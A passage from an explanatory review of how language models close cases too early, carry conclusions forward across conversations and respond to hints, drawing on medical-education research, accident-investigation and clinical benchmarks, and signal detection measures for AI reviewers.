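Another measure in the paper suggests that many of the failed lists were largely right. When the researchers averaged the proportion correct instead of counting only perfect answers, the models scored 81% to 90% overall. In a regression, scores on differential diagnosis questions were only about eight percentage points lower than scores on questions about which tests to order. A gap this small would be surprising if the models had usually named one condition and stopped.

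Rao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their results do show that models seldom compile a perfect list early in a case, when information is scarce. But the failure rate counts lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short, so it can't establish how often a model closed early.

The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and the oldest included Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their makers have since released successors. The researchers left optional reasoning modes off, so the results show what the models did by default rather than the best they could do.

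### Investigators that may leave a case open

An exam question implies that an answer is expected, but accident investigators often report that they could not determine the cause. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) builds a test around that possibility. Its dataset, Nautil, contains 731 cases of aviation, rail, shipping and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and computer server failures. In all but the server cases, the official report determines whether the right decision is to close the case or leave it open.

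The model starts with a short brief, a question about what caused the incident, and usually four items of evidence. It also gets an index of everything else in the file, with titles that don't give away the conclusion. A typical file has 115 items and the largest has 682. In each turn, the model writes a note on its current hypotheses and can request up to twelve items, which arrive in the next message. Within 15 turns, it has to declare the case closed and state the cause, or declare it not closed and name the missing evidence.

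The main test set has 64 cases, 23 with an established cause and 41 without. Bi and colleagues score a model by averaging the percentage of the 23 that it closes and the percentage of the 41 that it leaves open. A model that closes every case therefore scores 50.

The researchers found a weakness in this score in their own data. Reports from the four boards that investigate transport and chemical accidents usually establish a cause, whereas the American aviation and vehicle-defect files in the collection usually do not. A rule based only on where a case came from scores 83.0, higher than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (79.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (81.8). If the researchers had reported only these scores, readers could not have told whether the models had weighed the evidence or recognised the type of report.

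They therefore also calculated scores within each source, where the rule can score no more than 50. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 77.0 and GPT-6 Sol 73.0, so both distinguished between cases of the same kind to some extent. These figures are imprecise because two of the three sources had only two or three cases that the model should have closed.

In a further test, the researchers took 23 cases that GPT-6 Sol had closed and deleted every item it had cited in support of its conclusion. As a control, they deleted the same number of other items from the same file. A model that closes cases because of the evidence should close far fewer when the cited items are deleted than in the control.

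| Share of cases closed (%) | Other items removed | Supporting items removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 92.8 | −7.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6 | 34.8 | −47.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 92.8 | 87.0 | −5.8 |
| The same small model after training | 52.2 | 26.1 | −26.1 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash still closed nearly every case after the researchers removed the items GPT-6 Sol had cited. Since they removed only those items, Gemini may sometimes have found other sufficient evidence in the file. That choice also favours GPT-6 Sol in the comparison. Still, GPT-6 Sol's closures fell by more than half, so at least one of the two leading models adjusted its decisions to the evidence. This is in tension with the paper's claim that knowing when to close does not come with capability.

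In the study's best-known figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the test cases, but 91% of its answers overstated the evidence by presenting as established what the file only suggested. Just 9% were both right about the cause and free of overstatement. GPT-6 Sol was the judge for these figures. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the share with overstatement fell to 55%, and the share that were right and not overstated rose to 42%.

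One case shows why judges might disagree. A small aircraft took off, failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found low compression in one engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the accident to reduced engine power and wrote that the reason for the low compression could not be determined, but it still closed the case. Its decision was wrong by the study's rule, although its explanation came close to the official one. The small untrained model made a plainer mistake by treating the unsupervised test as proof of an engine defect.

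Nautil mostly measures the first failure, since the undetermined cases lack the evidence that would settle them. It also suggests that a model can learn to withhold a conclusion. Bi and colleagues trained the small model on example investigations, and its rate of overstatement fell from 97% to 35%, again with GPT-6 Sol as the judge. When they left out the examples that ended with an open case, the trained model never left a case open. But the model trained on all the examples closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. A further round of training, which rewarded only correct decisions about whether to close a case, raised this to 81% but made the decisions depend less on the evidence.

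### Stopping the search early

Some information isn't on the page, but a model could get it by asking. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models twenty difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round the model could request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis and a plan.

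The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. In that round, some requested only one or two items before answering, so they never saw the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that gathered more of the information also tended to score higher overall, but this is a correlation across models, and more capable models may be better at both gathering and interpreting information.

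Braitsch and colleagues also report strong anchoring. When a model's first diagnosis was not fully correct, its final one was also not fully correct in 65.6% of cases. But the final round demanded a more exact diagnosis, and even models that started with a correct one ended with a fully correct one only 49% of the time, compared with 34% for those that started wrong. Some of that gap would exist without anchoring, because strong models and easy cases do well in both rounds. The best models corrected most of their early errors (all six for Claude Opus 4.5 and seven of eight for Claude Opus 4.6), while a weaker model, Qwen3 Next 80B, corrected one of 14.

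The models' written reasoning showed few signs of these problems. The researchers found biases or other process errors in only 89 of 1,008 reasoning records, although the models often failed to give a fully correct diagnosis. The evidence of early stopping was in the tests the models had not requested, which a reader can't identify from the reasoning without knowing which tests were available.

*CLIMB* (2026) is a more controlled test of stopping after a first finding. It uses consultations in which the patient has two conditions, which were equally severe in one part of the study. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other, although it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis. As in radiologists' satisfaction of search, the first diagnosis was correct and the mistake was to stop there. This matters for reviewing because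 a paper or program with one error may well have another.

### When a model commits to an answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can interrupt the chain at different points and check which answer the model would give at each. This shows closure more directly than a wrong final answer does.

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) tracked which answer a model preferred as it reasoned through multiple-choice questions about images. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025. For the questions it answered wrongly, they measured its preference among the options at the start of the reasoning, at the end and at three points in between. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it. In the rest, the model settled on its wrong answer only in the second half of its reasoning,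 so early commitment explains a minority of its mistakes.

The researchers then tested whether the image still counted against the wrong answer. They kept the question and the reasoning the same, replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, and measured how much each option's score changed. At the end of the reasoning, the real image supported the correct option more strongly than the wrong one, but the model still preferred the wrong one. This is a clear case of the second failure, because the model had the contrary evidence and was still partly influenced by it. Pan and colleagues corrected some of the answers by shifting part of the model's attention from its own text to the relevant parts of the image. The average gain across six models was a modest 2.6 percentage points.

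Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a single everyday question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the small open model Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times. Neither letting it reason at length before answering nor telling it that the car was parked in the user's driveway helped much. In one run, its reasoning covered the weather and the effort of walking but included only a brief mention of where the car might be.

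Jo also used a second model, trained to interpret the first one's internal activity, to estimate which answer the first model favoured just before it gave one. The estimate was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. The 15 included five of the six runs that went on to give the correct answer. If those readings are right, an early leaning isn't necessarily final. But the sample was small, and the readings depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the second model. The experiment also tested only one small model on one trick question, so it can't establish how often larger models commit early on real work.

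Settling on an answer partway through is sometimes reasonable. *MamaReason* (2026) examined the reasoning of clinical models for points where a model explicitly chose the same diagnosis a second time. That diagnosis matched the final one in 84 of 91 cases for one version of the model and 67 of 72 for another. Most of the reasoning after that point left the diagnosis unchanged, but some of the later changes made it more accurate. Stopping the model at its second choice would save time but lose those corrections.

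### Momentum in conversations and records

In a hospital, diagnostic momentum carries a conclusion from one person to the next. A language model can similarly carry a conclusion forward from its own earlier messages, which are part of its input every time it replies.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this with tasks that models could usually complete from a single message. They split each task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals how many snowballs he needs, how many he can make in an hour and how quickly they melt. The 15 models, among them GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than when they got everything at once. When the models got all the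 pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the tasks had not removed anything important.

In the programming and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that an early answer contains guesses about missing details, which the model then fails to discard. This correlation doesn't prove their explanation, because some problems may both invite early guesses and be harder to solve.

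A second experiment gives better evidence. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every piece of the task as a list in a single message, and the model had one more try. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on this try, compared with 90.9 when the same list was the only message. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The model had the same facts in one place both times, so something in the earlier exchange lowered the scores. The model's own previous attempts are a likely cause. Successive attempts also grew longer, which suggests that the models were adding to their old answers instead of starting again.

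All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so the size of the effect may have changed. In the study, however, the strongest models lost about as much as the weakest, and the two that reasoned before answering did no better.

Language models don't always keep their first conclusion. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which clinical models abandoned a correct first assessment in favour of a later suggestion. Laban and Hayashi found that when models summarised documents that arrived over eight messages, the final summaries cited documents from the last message more than twice as often as those from the second or third. A model may therefore stick too firmly to its first answer or give too much weight to the most recent message, but only the first error resembles medical momentum.

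A conclusion can also gain momentum because the next reader accepts it as fact. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would accept invented clinical details. According to Medical Economics (2025), they gave six models 300 physician-written cases, each with one false detail. Omar and colleagues found that the models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%.

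Newer models are not necessarily better at this than GPT-4o. The software vendor Respan reports that a 2026 follow-up with the same method found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

Elaborating on an invented test result differs from premature closure because the case may contain nothing that contradicts the invention. The model's mistake is to accept the premise without questioning it. The experiment is still relevant to momentum, because a doctor who inherits the label "heart failure" also has to decide whether to question it. A later study from the same group comes closer to a real handover. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note "as if it were standard care". Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says the style of a claim affects these models more than whether it is correct.

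### How far the medical analogy holds

Fatigue, one of Croskerry's causes of premature closure, has no direct counterpart in a language model. If each review starts a new conversation, the model is in the same state for the hundredth paper as for the first. The nearest equivalent is a decline within a single long conversation. In the blood cancer cases, the average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the third, and Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the growing record may have contributed.

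Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Laban and Hayashi found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became markedly less reliable when a task was split over even two messages. Unlike a tired doctor, a model can go wrong near the start of its work, and starting a new conversation clears whatever has built up. Limiting an AI reviewer's workload at a hospital or journal would therefore do nothing to prevent early closure, but using a new conversation for each piece of work might help.

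Al Essa and colleagues blame confidence for premature closure in medical students. That explanation fits language models better, but it covers two problems. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may be overconfident in a wrong diagnosis, or may have low confidence and answer anyway because its training favours responding. The first problem calls for better confidence estimates and the second for a different policy on when to answer.

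The results of Handler and colleagues suggest that the second problem is real. The safety prompt lowered the rate of false answers to the altered examination questions by 7 to 26 percentage points in four of the models, and hardly changed their accuracy on the intact ones. If the prompt had made them abstain more often at random, they would also have lost correct answers. They must therefore have been able to detect, to some degree, which questions lacked a right answer, yet without the prompt they answered many of those anyway. Doctors under pressure to give a patient an answer may do the same, but adding a single instruction is an unusually easy remedy. It was incomplete, since these four models still gave false answers to 42% to 66% of the altered questions.

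Handover is the closest parallel, but a model that takes over a patient can read the entire record in seconds, unlike the hurried night resident in the heart failure case. The repeated list in Laban and Hayashi's experiment shows that having all the facts may not be enough when the record also contains an earlier wrong answer. But their models were continuing their own work, and those in Omar and colleagues' experiment read a single false statement. None of these studies tested for diagnostic momentum by passing one conclusion through a series of models and measuring whether it became more certain at each step.

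Closure is in one respect easier to study in models than in doctors. Researchers can have a model diagnose the same case again with one test result missing and no memory of its first answer, whereas a doctor would remember the patient. The evidence-removal test in Nautil depends on this. Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning, although the blood cancer study shows that the reasoning can look sound when the search was inadequate.

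The objection about missing knowledge also applies to models. A model that overlooks a contradictory finding may have stopped too early, or it may have lacked the knowledge to interpret the finding. In the simulations by Prakash and colleagues, a senior colleague's questions helped to distinguish between these explanations, but most of the studies of models ended with the model's answer. To distinguish between them in a model, a researcher has to give the same model a hint about what it missed and check whether it then identifies the problem.

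## What counts as a hint and what it changes

Hints differ in how much of the reviewer's work they leave to the model. "Check this carefully" leaves the model to find the error itself, whereas "200 of the 500 test cases were in the training data" leaves it only to agree. If the first hint is enough, the model could probably have found the error already but did not check for it. If only the second works, the model may have shown only that it can understand the hint. Interpreting a hint gap therefore requires knowing how much the hint gave away, and whether it helped the model tell flawed work from sound work or just made it more likely to object.

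### A hint ladder

A hint ladder is a series of requests about the same material, each revealing more about the error than the last. The example below again uses the report on the image-sorting program, in which an appendix table undermines the claimed accuracy of 94%.

| What the hint gives away | Request | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Assess this report." | Decide what to check, find the error and explain it |
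| A general call for scrutiny | "Assess this report critically. Check whether the evidence supports the conclusion." | The same, with an instruction to look |
| That an error exists | "This report contains a serious error. What is it?" | Find and explain it |
| Its type | "This report contains a serious error in how the team separated test data from training data. What is it?" | Find the relevant passage and work out what went wrong |
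| Its location | "The error in separating the data shows in the appendix table. What is it?" | Read the table and connect it with the 94% |
| Its full description | "200 of the 500 test cases were also in the training data. Does this affect the result?" | Judge whether it matters |

Tests of AI reviewers differ in how much of a hint they give. Zubeldia and colleagues gave their models the weakest hint, a one-sentence request. GPT-4o got a stronger one, an instruction to check for mistakes, which helped it count the municipalities of Ortegal. Tyen and colleagues went further and told their models where the mistake was. A model's success on one of these tests is weak evidence of how it would do on another.

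Telling a model that a report contains an error differs more than it seems from instructing it to scrutinise the report. A model can follow the instruction and properly conclude that the report is sound. The statement that an error exists is a claim about the report, and it implies that a favourable verdict would be wrong and that the model should keep looking if it has found only a misspelt name.

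Whether the type of an error or its location is the stronger hint depends on the report. Suppose a report makes 200 statements that a reviewer could check, of which 15 concern the separation of the data and five are in the appendix table. Naming the type narrows the search to 15 statements, and naming the table narrows it to five. If the appendix instead ran to 40 pages and held 120 of the statements, "it's in the appendix" would narrow the search much less. Two evaluations that both supply the location may therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on whether that location is a line, a page or a chapter. Teachers also grade cues by how specific they are. In *Unboxing Electronic Flashcards*, a framework for medical students' study cards, the least specific cues name only the class of knowledge that the answer belongs to, such as medications, and the most specific cues list the possible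 answers.

The highest hint level hardly tests discovery, since a model that agrees with everything would pass. Comparing adjacent hint levels is more informative than comparing the lowest with the highest. If a model fails when told only that an error exists but succeeds when told the type of error, it needed help choosing what to check. A model that fails even when told the location may not understand why the overlap matters.

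### Three effects of a hint

A hint can supply information, direct attention, or lower the threshold for objecting.

A hint supplies information when it contains something that the material doesn't. If the team had left the table out of its report, even a careful reviewer couldn't have found the overlap, and a hint that mentioned it would have supplied the missing evidence. Doctors supply information in this way when they send radiologists a patient's symptoms along with a scan. The review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* includes three studies that measured the share of abnormalities radiologists found with and without this information. The share was higher with the information in all three, rising from 38% to 52% in one of them. In two of the three, the radiologists also became better at recognizing normal scans, so they were not simply reporting more abnormalities.

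A hint directs attention when it makes the reviewer look at evidence that was already there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect. The researchers gave a model the transcript of a medical consultation and a note based on it, and asked it to score the note. Some notes lacked a fact that the transcript established, such as a patient's allergy. The model also scored a version of each of these notes with the fact restored. It gave the complete version the higher score in 57% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

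When Fox and colleagues added a list of the transcript's facts to the request, the figure was 63%, though from a single run. It rose to 79% when they had the model decide whether the note contained each fact on such a list. The lists added no new information, because another model had extracted them from the same transcript. Greater suspicion can't explain the gain either, since it would have lowered the scores of both notes in a pair. The model needed specific facts to look for and had to answer for each one separately.

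A hint lowers the threshold for reporting when it makes the reviewer mention things it noticed but would otherwise have left out. A model might notice the 200 shared cases, judge them minor and omit them from a short review. A request for scrutiny could lead it to report them, along with a dozen harmless details it had been right to omit.

A single sentence can have all three effects. "This report contains a serious error in how the team separated test data from training data" gives the model new information (that the error exists), points to the passages on data, and makes it wrong to report no error. A count of the errors found can't separate these effects.

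### Borderline cases

The definition of a hint is meant to be broad, and some common practices test its limits.

**A standing checklist** counts as a hint. A journal might ask its AI reviewer to check every paper for overlap between test and training data. That instruction would make the error in this report much easier to find, even though whoever wrote it knew nothing about the report. Unlike the hints on the upper rungs of the ladder, a checklist doesn't require anyone to suspect the particular report, but it only helps reviewers find the errors it lists.

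*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) reports how much a checklist's effect depends on its contents. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, some with a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The students knew the list might not include the right one.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Mean confidence (10 to 100) |
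|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

Only the list with the correct diagnosis made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The general instruction, which resembles a call for scrutiny, had little effect. The list without the correct diagnosis didn't help either, but it made students more confident than they were with no list. A checklist for AI reviewers could also make an editor too confident if the editor took a completed list as evidence that the paper had no other faults.

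Checklists can also help after a reviewer has reached a conclusion. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to check their reading of a heart tracing. A model can also write its own checklist for each piece of work, as in the experiment by Fox and colleagues, so the checks fit the material and nobody has to anticipate them.

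A sceptical instruction such as "Be ruthless, most reports like this are wrong" counts as a hint even though it doesn't mention data or appendices. It is a general call for scrutiny that also gives some information about how common errors are. Its most likely effect is on the AI's threshold for reporting an error, so an evaluator who uses it has to count false alarms with particular care.

**A shortened document.** Sending only the appendix table and the paragraph with the headline figure hints at where to look, even if the request is still "assess this", because the model has far less to search. Part of a dispute over AI systems that find security flaws concerns this kind of help, since a model given only the faulty function has been shown where to look. Shortening can also make an error harder to find by removing the passage that exposes it. The amount of text may also affect how readily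 a model objects. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* hypothesizes that a longer record of how a recommendation came about makes a model that checks it reject more sound recommendations. A fair comparison would cut another copy of the document to the same length around a passage with no error.

**A follow-up "are you sure?"** contains no information about the report, but if a person asks it only when the model has got something wrong, it reveals that an error exists. If a program asks it after every answer, it is a general request for scrutiny. In the simulations by Prakash and colleagues, the senior colleague asked what else the illness could be when the diagnosis was wrong, so a doctor who knew that rule could have inferred the mistake from the question. The wording of a request is therefore not always enough to place it on the ladder.

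A multiple-choice format is a hint, because asking a model which of four weaknesses is the most serious shows it the answer along with three distractors. Medical educators have studied this for decades as the cueing effect, in which examinees score differently when they choose from options than when they produce the answer themselves.

### The cueing effect in examinations

van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, tested 375 Dutch medical students in two courses. Each student answered the questions both ways, once with options and once by writing an answer of a few words, in random order. Comparing only the format that each student met first, the average score in a course on metabolism was 71.2% with options and 57.0% without. In a course on abdominal diseases it was 70.0% with options and 51.6% without. They cite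 an earlier British study by Sam and colleagues with a similar gap, 69.7% against 52.4%. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* mentions a smaller reported advantage of 11 points.

Guessing could explain about 12 of the 18 points. Each question in the abdominal course had four options, so students who knew 51.6% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 64%. The remaining six points would have to come from recognising an answer they couldn't recall, or from ruling out implausible options. van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for guessing. Tests of AI reviewers have the same problem whenever a hint leaves only a few candidates, because a model that picks one at random will sometimes be right.

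The options also misled some students. In the abdominal course, students who wrote their answers first got a median of 20.8% of the questions wrong without options and then right with them. For 4.2% of the questions, they wrote the right answer and then chose a wrong option. On one question in the metabolism course, 38.5% of the students who saw the options first chose a wrong one but later gave the right answer unaided. A plausible wrong option can thus draw people away from something they know, and a hint that names the wrong type of error could do the same to a reviewer.

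Answer options continued to affect students after the options were removed. In the metabolism course, students who had already seen the options scored 72.3% on the written questions, compared with 57.0% for those who had not. For the same reason, a researcher who gives a model progressively stronger hints should start a new conversation for each one.

*An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* summarises the view of Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, two researchers in medical education, who accept that options give cues but conclude that the format influences what a test measures less than people tend to think. This is compatible with the Dutch scores, because if options raise everyone's marks by a similar amount, the examination will still rank the students in much the same order. But a hint gap is a difference in the level of performance,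 and a good ranking doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would find with no options to choose from.

### Measuring discrimination and threshold separately

Signal detection theory can show whether a hint has improved a reviewer's judgement or only made it readier to object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an observer who must say yes or no, and who says yes when an impression is stronger than some criterion. For a reviewer, the impression is how suspicious a report seems. Flawed reports seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so any criterion will lead the reviewer to miss some flawed reports or object to some sound ones.

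The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It can be calculated from two observable rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer that objects to flawed and sound reports equally often has a d′ of 0, however often it objects.

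In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the observer has a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2. If the observer became more cautious and raised the criterion by 1.5 standard deviations, hits would fall to 50% and false alarms to 2.3%, but d′ would still be 2. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would give 62 percentage points before the change and 48 after it, as if the observer had become worse at the task. Stanislaw and Todorov warn against this subtraction because it mixes sensitivity with bias.

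A second measure, c, gives the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion? (2026)*, which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, defines c as minus half the sum of the two z values. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the observer says yes readily. In the example, c rises from −0.5 to 1 when the observer becomes cautious.

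Instructions can change the criterion without changing sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent. Asking an AI reviewer to scrutinize work may likewise change how willing it is to report errors without changing how well it distinguishes errors from correct work.

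Fox and colleagues report such a case. They ran two versions of a prompt on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labelled, 156 of which contained an error. One version also asked whether the note was complete. None of the errors was an omission, but hits still rose from 87.8% to 96.8% with this question, and false alarms rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. The hit rate alone would suggest an improvement, but the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 35 percentage points to 24. By the formula, d′ was about 1.1 without the question and 1.2 with it. Fox and colleagues also used the model's graded scores to estimate how often it would rate a flawed text as worse than a sound one, and got 0.80 and 0.81 for the two versions. The added question made the model flag more texts, both flawed and sound, but barely changed how well it distinguished between them.

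A lower threshold isn't always a fault, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)*, a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule. The reviewer should object when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where

β = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (stakes on sound work ÷ stakes on flawed work)

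The stakes on sound work are the value of clearing it plus the harm of a false alarm, and the stakes on flawed work are the value of catching the flaw plus the harm of missing it. If 10 of 100 reports are flawed and the two stakes are equal, the threshold β is 9, and the reviewer should demand strong evidence before objecting. If the reviewer is then told that half the reports are flawed, β falls to 1, and a good reviewer will object far more often. Learning that an error exists should therefore change the threshold.

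Models may adjust too much when told how common something is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models to judge whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and varied what the models were told about how common each kind was. Before they were trained as assistants, the models adjusted their answers less than the stated frequencies warranted, but after that training most adjusted more than was warranted. Judging authorship isn't the same as finding errors, but the result gives a reason to think that an assistant told to expect mistakes will report too many.

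When the evaluator explicitly tells the model that an error exists, a yes-or-no verdict is useless because the model already has the answer. The evaluator has to score whether the model names the right error. The evaluator can count false alarms only by making the same statement about material without errors (a placebo hint).

### One judge under three prompts

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for a worked comparison of hints. The researchers started with model-written explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes. Each explanation went step by step from what the picture showed to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers made flawed versions by removing a necessary step (an omission), reversing a claim so that it clashed with another (a contradiction), or adding a detail that neither the picture nor the text supported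 (a hallucination).

They then tried three prompts for a model acting as judge. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three types and asked which, if any, was present. The omission-targeted prompt also told the judge to check whether a premise necessary for the verdict was missing.

| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught | d′ for omissions |
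|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

The d′ values come from putting the percentages into the formula; Park and colleagues did not calculate them. They are approximate because the formula assumes a yes-or-no answer, while the judge was choosing among several types of error. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed explanations as among sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors (2026)* describes a version of the measure for cases where suspicion varies more among flawed explanations, but it requires graded confidence ratings.

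From the first prompt to the second, the share of omissions the judge caught rose by 48 percentage points, while it objected to sound explanations just as often. It had become better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, with no sign that it was more prone to object in general. The definitions may have led it to check for missing steps. They may also have changed what it counted as an error, since a judge could detect a missing step and reasonably classify it as neither a factual nor a logical mistake. The material may also have favoured the taxonomy prompt, because the researchers had screened the explanations with a model using the same list of error types when they built the test.

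The third, omission-targeted prompt mainly lowered the judge's threshold for objecting. The judge caught 11 percentage points more of the omissions, but it also objected to half of the sound explanations. It became worse at catching the other two types of error, and Park and colleagues suggest that it applied the category of omission too freely. The fall in d′ from 1.65 to 1.28 is small enough that it could be partly chance, but the rise in false alarms would matter in practice. If 10 of every 100 explanations had an omission and the rest were sound, the judge would catch about eight omissions and raise 18 false alarms with the taxonomy prompt, compared with nine and 45 with the omission-targeted prompt.

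Repeating a question was a poor substitute for asking a better one. When Park and colleagues gave a model each explanation five times, it identified contradictions every time but detected only 42% of the omissions even once.

In the same study, 800 people recruited online each read one explanation and answered the generic question. They reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with an omission, 66.3% of those with a hallucination and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. For omissions, their d′ was about 0.75, higher than the judge's under the same question but well below the judge's with definitions. Even these readers had a hint, because the question raised the possibility of an error. Those who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

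Whether the verdict looked right affected readers much as a hint would. When the verdict matched the label in the dataset, they objected to 4% of sound explanations and 31% of those with an omission. When it didn't match, they objected to 27% and 48%. A verdict that seemed wrong made readers more likely to object to the reasoning, even when it was sound. By the formula, they also became worse at telling sound explanations from those with an omission, with a d′ of about 0.6 compared with 1.3 when the verdict matched. The 1.3 is imprecise because the false-alarm rate behind it is only 4%.

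The effect of the explanation's tone is similarly ambiguous. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers less likely to detect errors. But these averages are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so they must include sound ones. Readers would produce the same pattern if they were generally reluctant to object to a confident writer.

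Park and colleagues object that relying on better prompts is circular. Whether a judge catches an error depends partly on whether the person who wrote the prompt already suspected that type of error, and the errors that most need a check are those nobody anticipated. The objection is weaker for broad types than for specific ones, since someone can define omissions once and use the definition in every review. But a judge given only definitions of omission, contradiction and hallucination still has no instruction to check whether a paper used an unsuitable statistical test.

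## Why a model may miss an error it can recognise

The judge that Park and colleagues tested caught far more omissions when it was given definitions of the error types, and it raised no more false alarms. It could therefore probably recognise many of those omissions without the definitions. There are four main explanations of why a model might miss errors it can recognise, and each predicts that a different kind of help will work.

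| Explanation | In the report on the image-sorting program | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | It doesn't know that testing on training data inflates accuracy | Only a hint that supplies the knowledge |
| It fails to retrieve the knowledge | It knows this, but nothing brings it to mind as it reads the appendix table | A partial cue, such as "data separation", or more reasoning |
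| It retrieves the knowledge but doesn't use it | It registers the 200 shared cases but still bases its verdict on the size of the test set | A statement that ties the overlap to the verdict |
| It notices the error but doesn't report it | It notes the problem while reasoning and leaves it out of the review | A request to list errors |

A full description of the error should help in almost every case, so telling the explanations apart requires weaker hints or evidence of what the model was doing before it answered.

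### Knowledge the model fails to retrieve

People often fail to produce a word they know. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone can describe what the word means and may know its first letter, but can't say the word. Hearing the first sound often brings back the rest. One theory is that the word's meaning and sound are both still in memory, but the connection between them is weak.

In 1973, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson argued that a cue helps someone remember to the extent that it matches what the person stored, a principle known as encoding specificity. For example, someone who learned the word "bank" in a sentence about a river might recall it more easily from "water" than from "money".

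Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether a similar cue helps language models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. The researchers asked 16 open models short factual questions, then asked them again with the first token of the right answer already at the start of the reply. The main results exclude questions with one-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer. On the remaining English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

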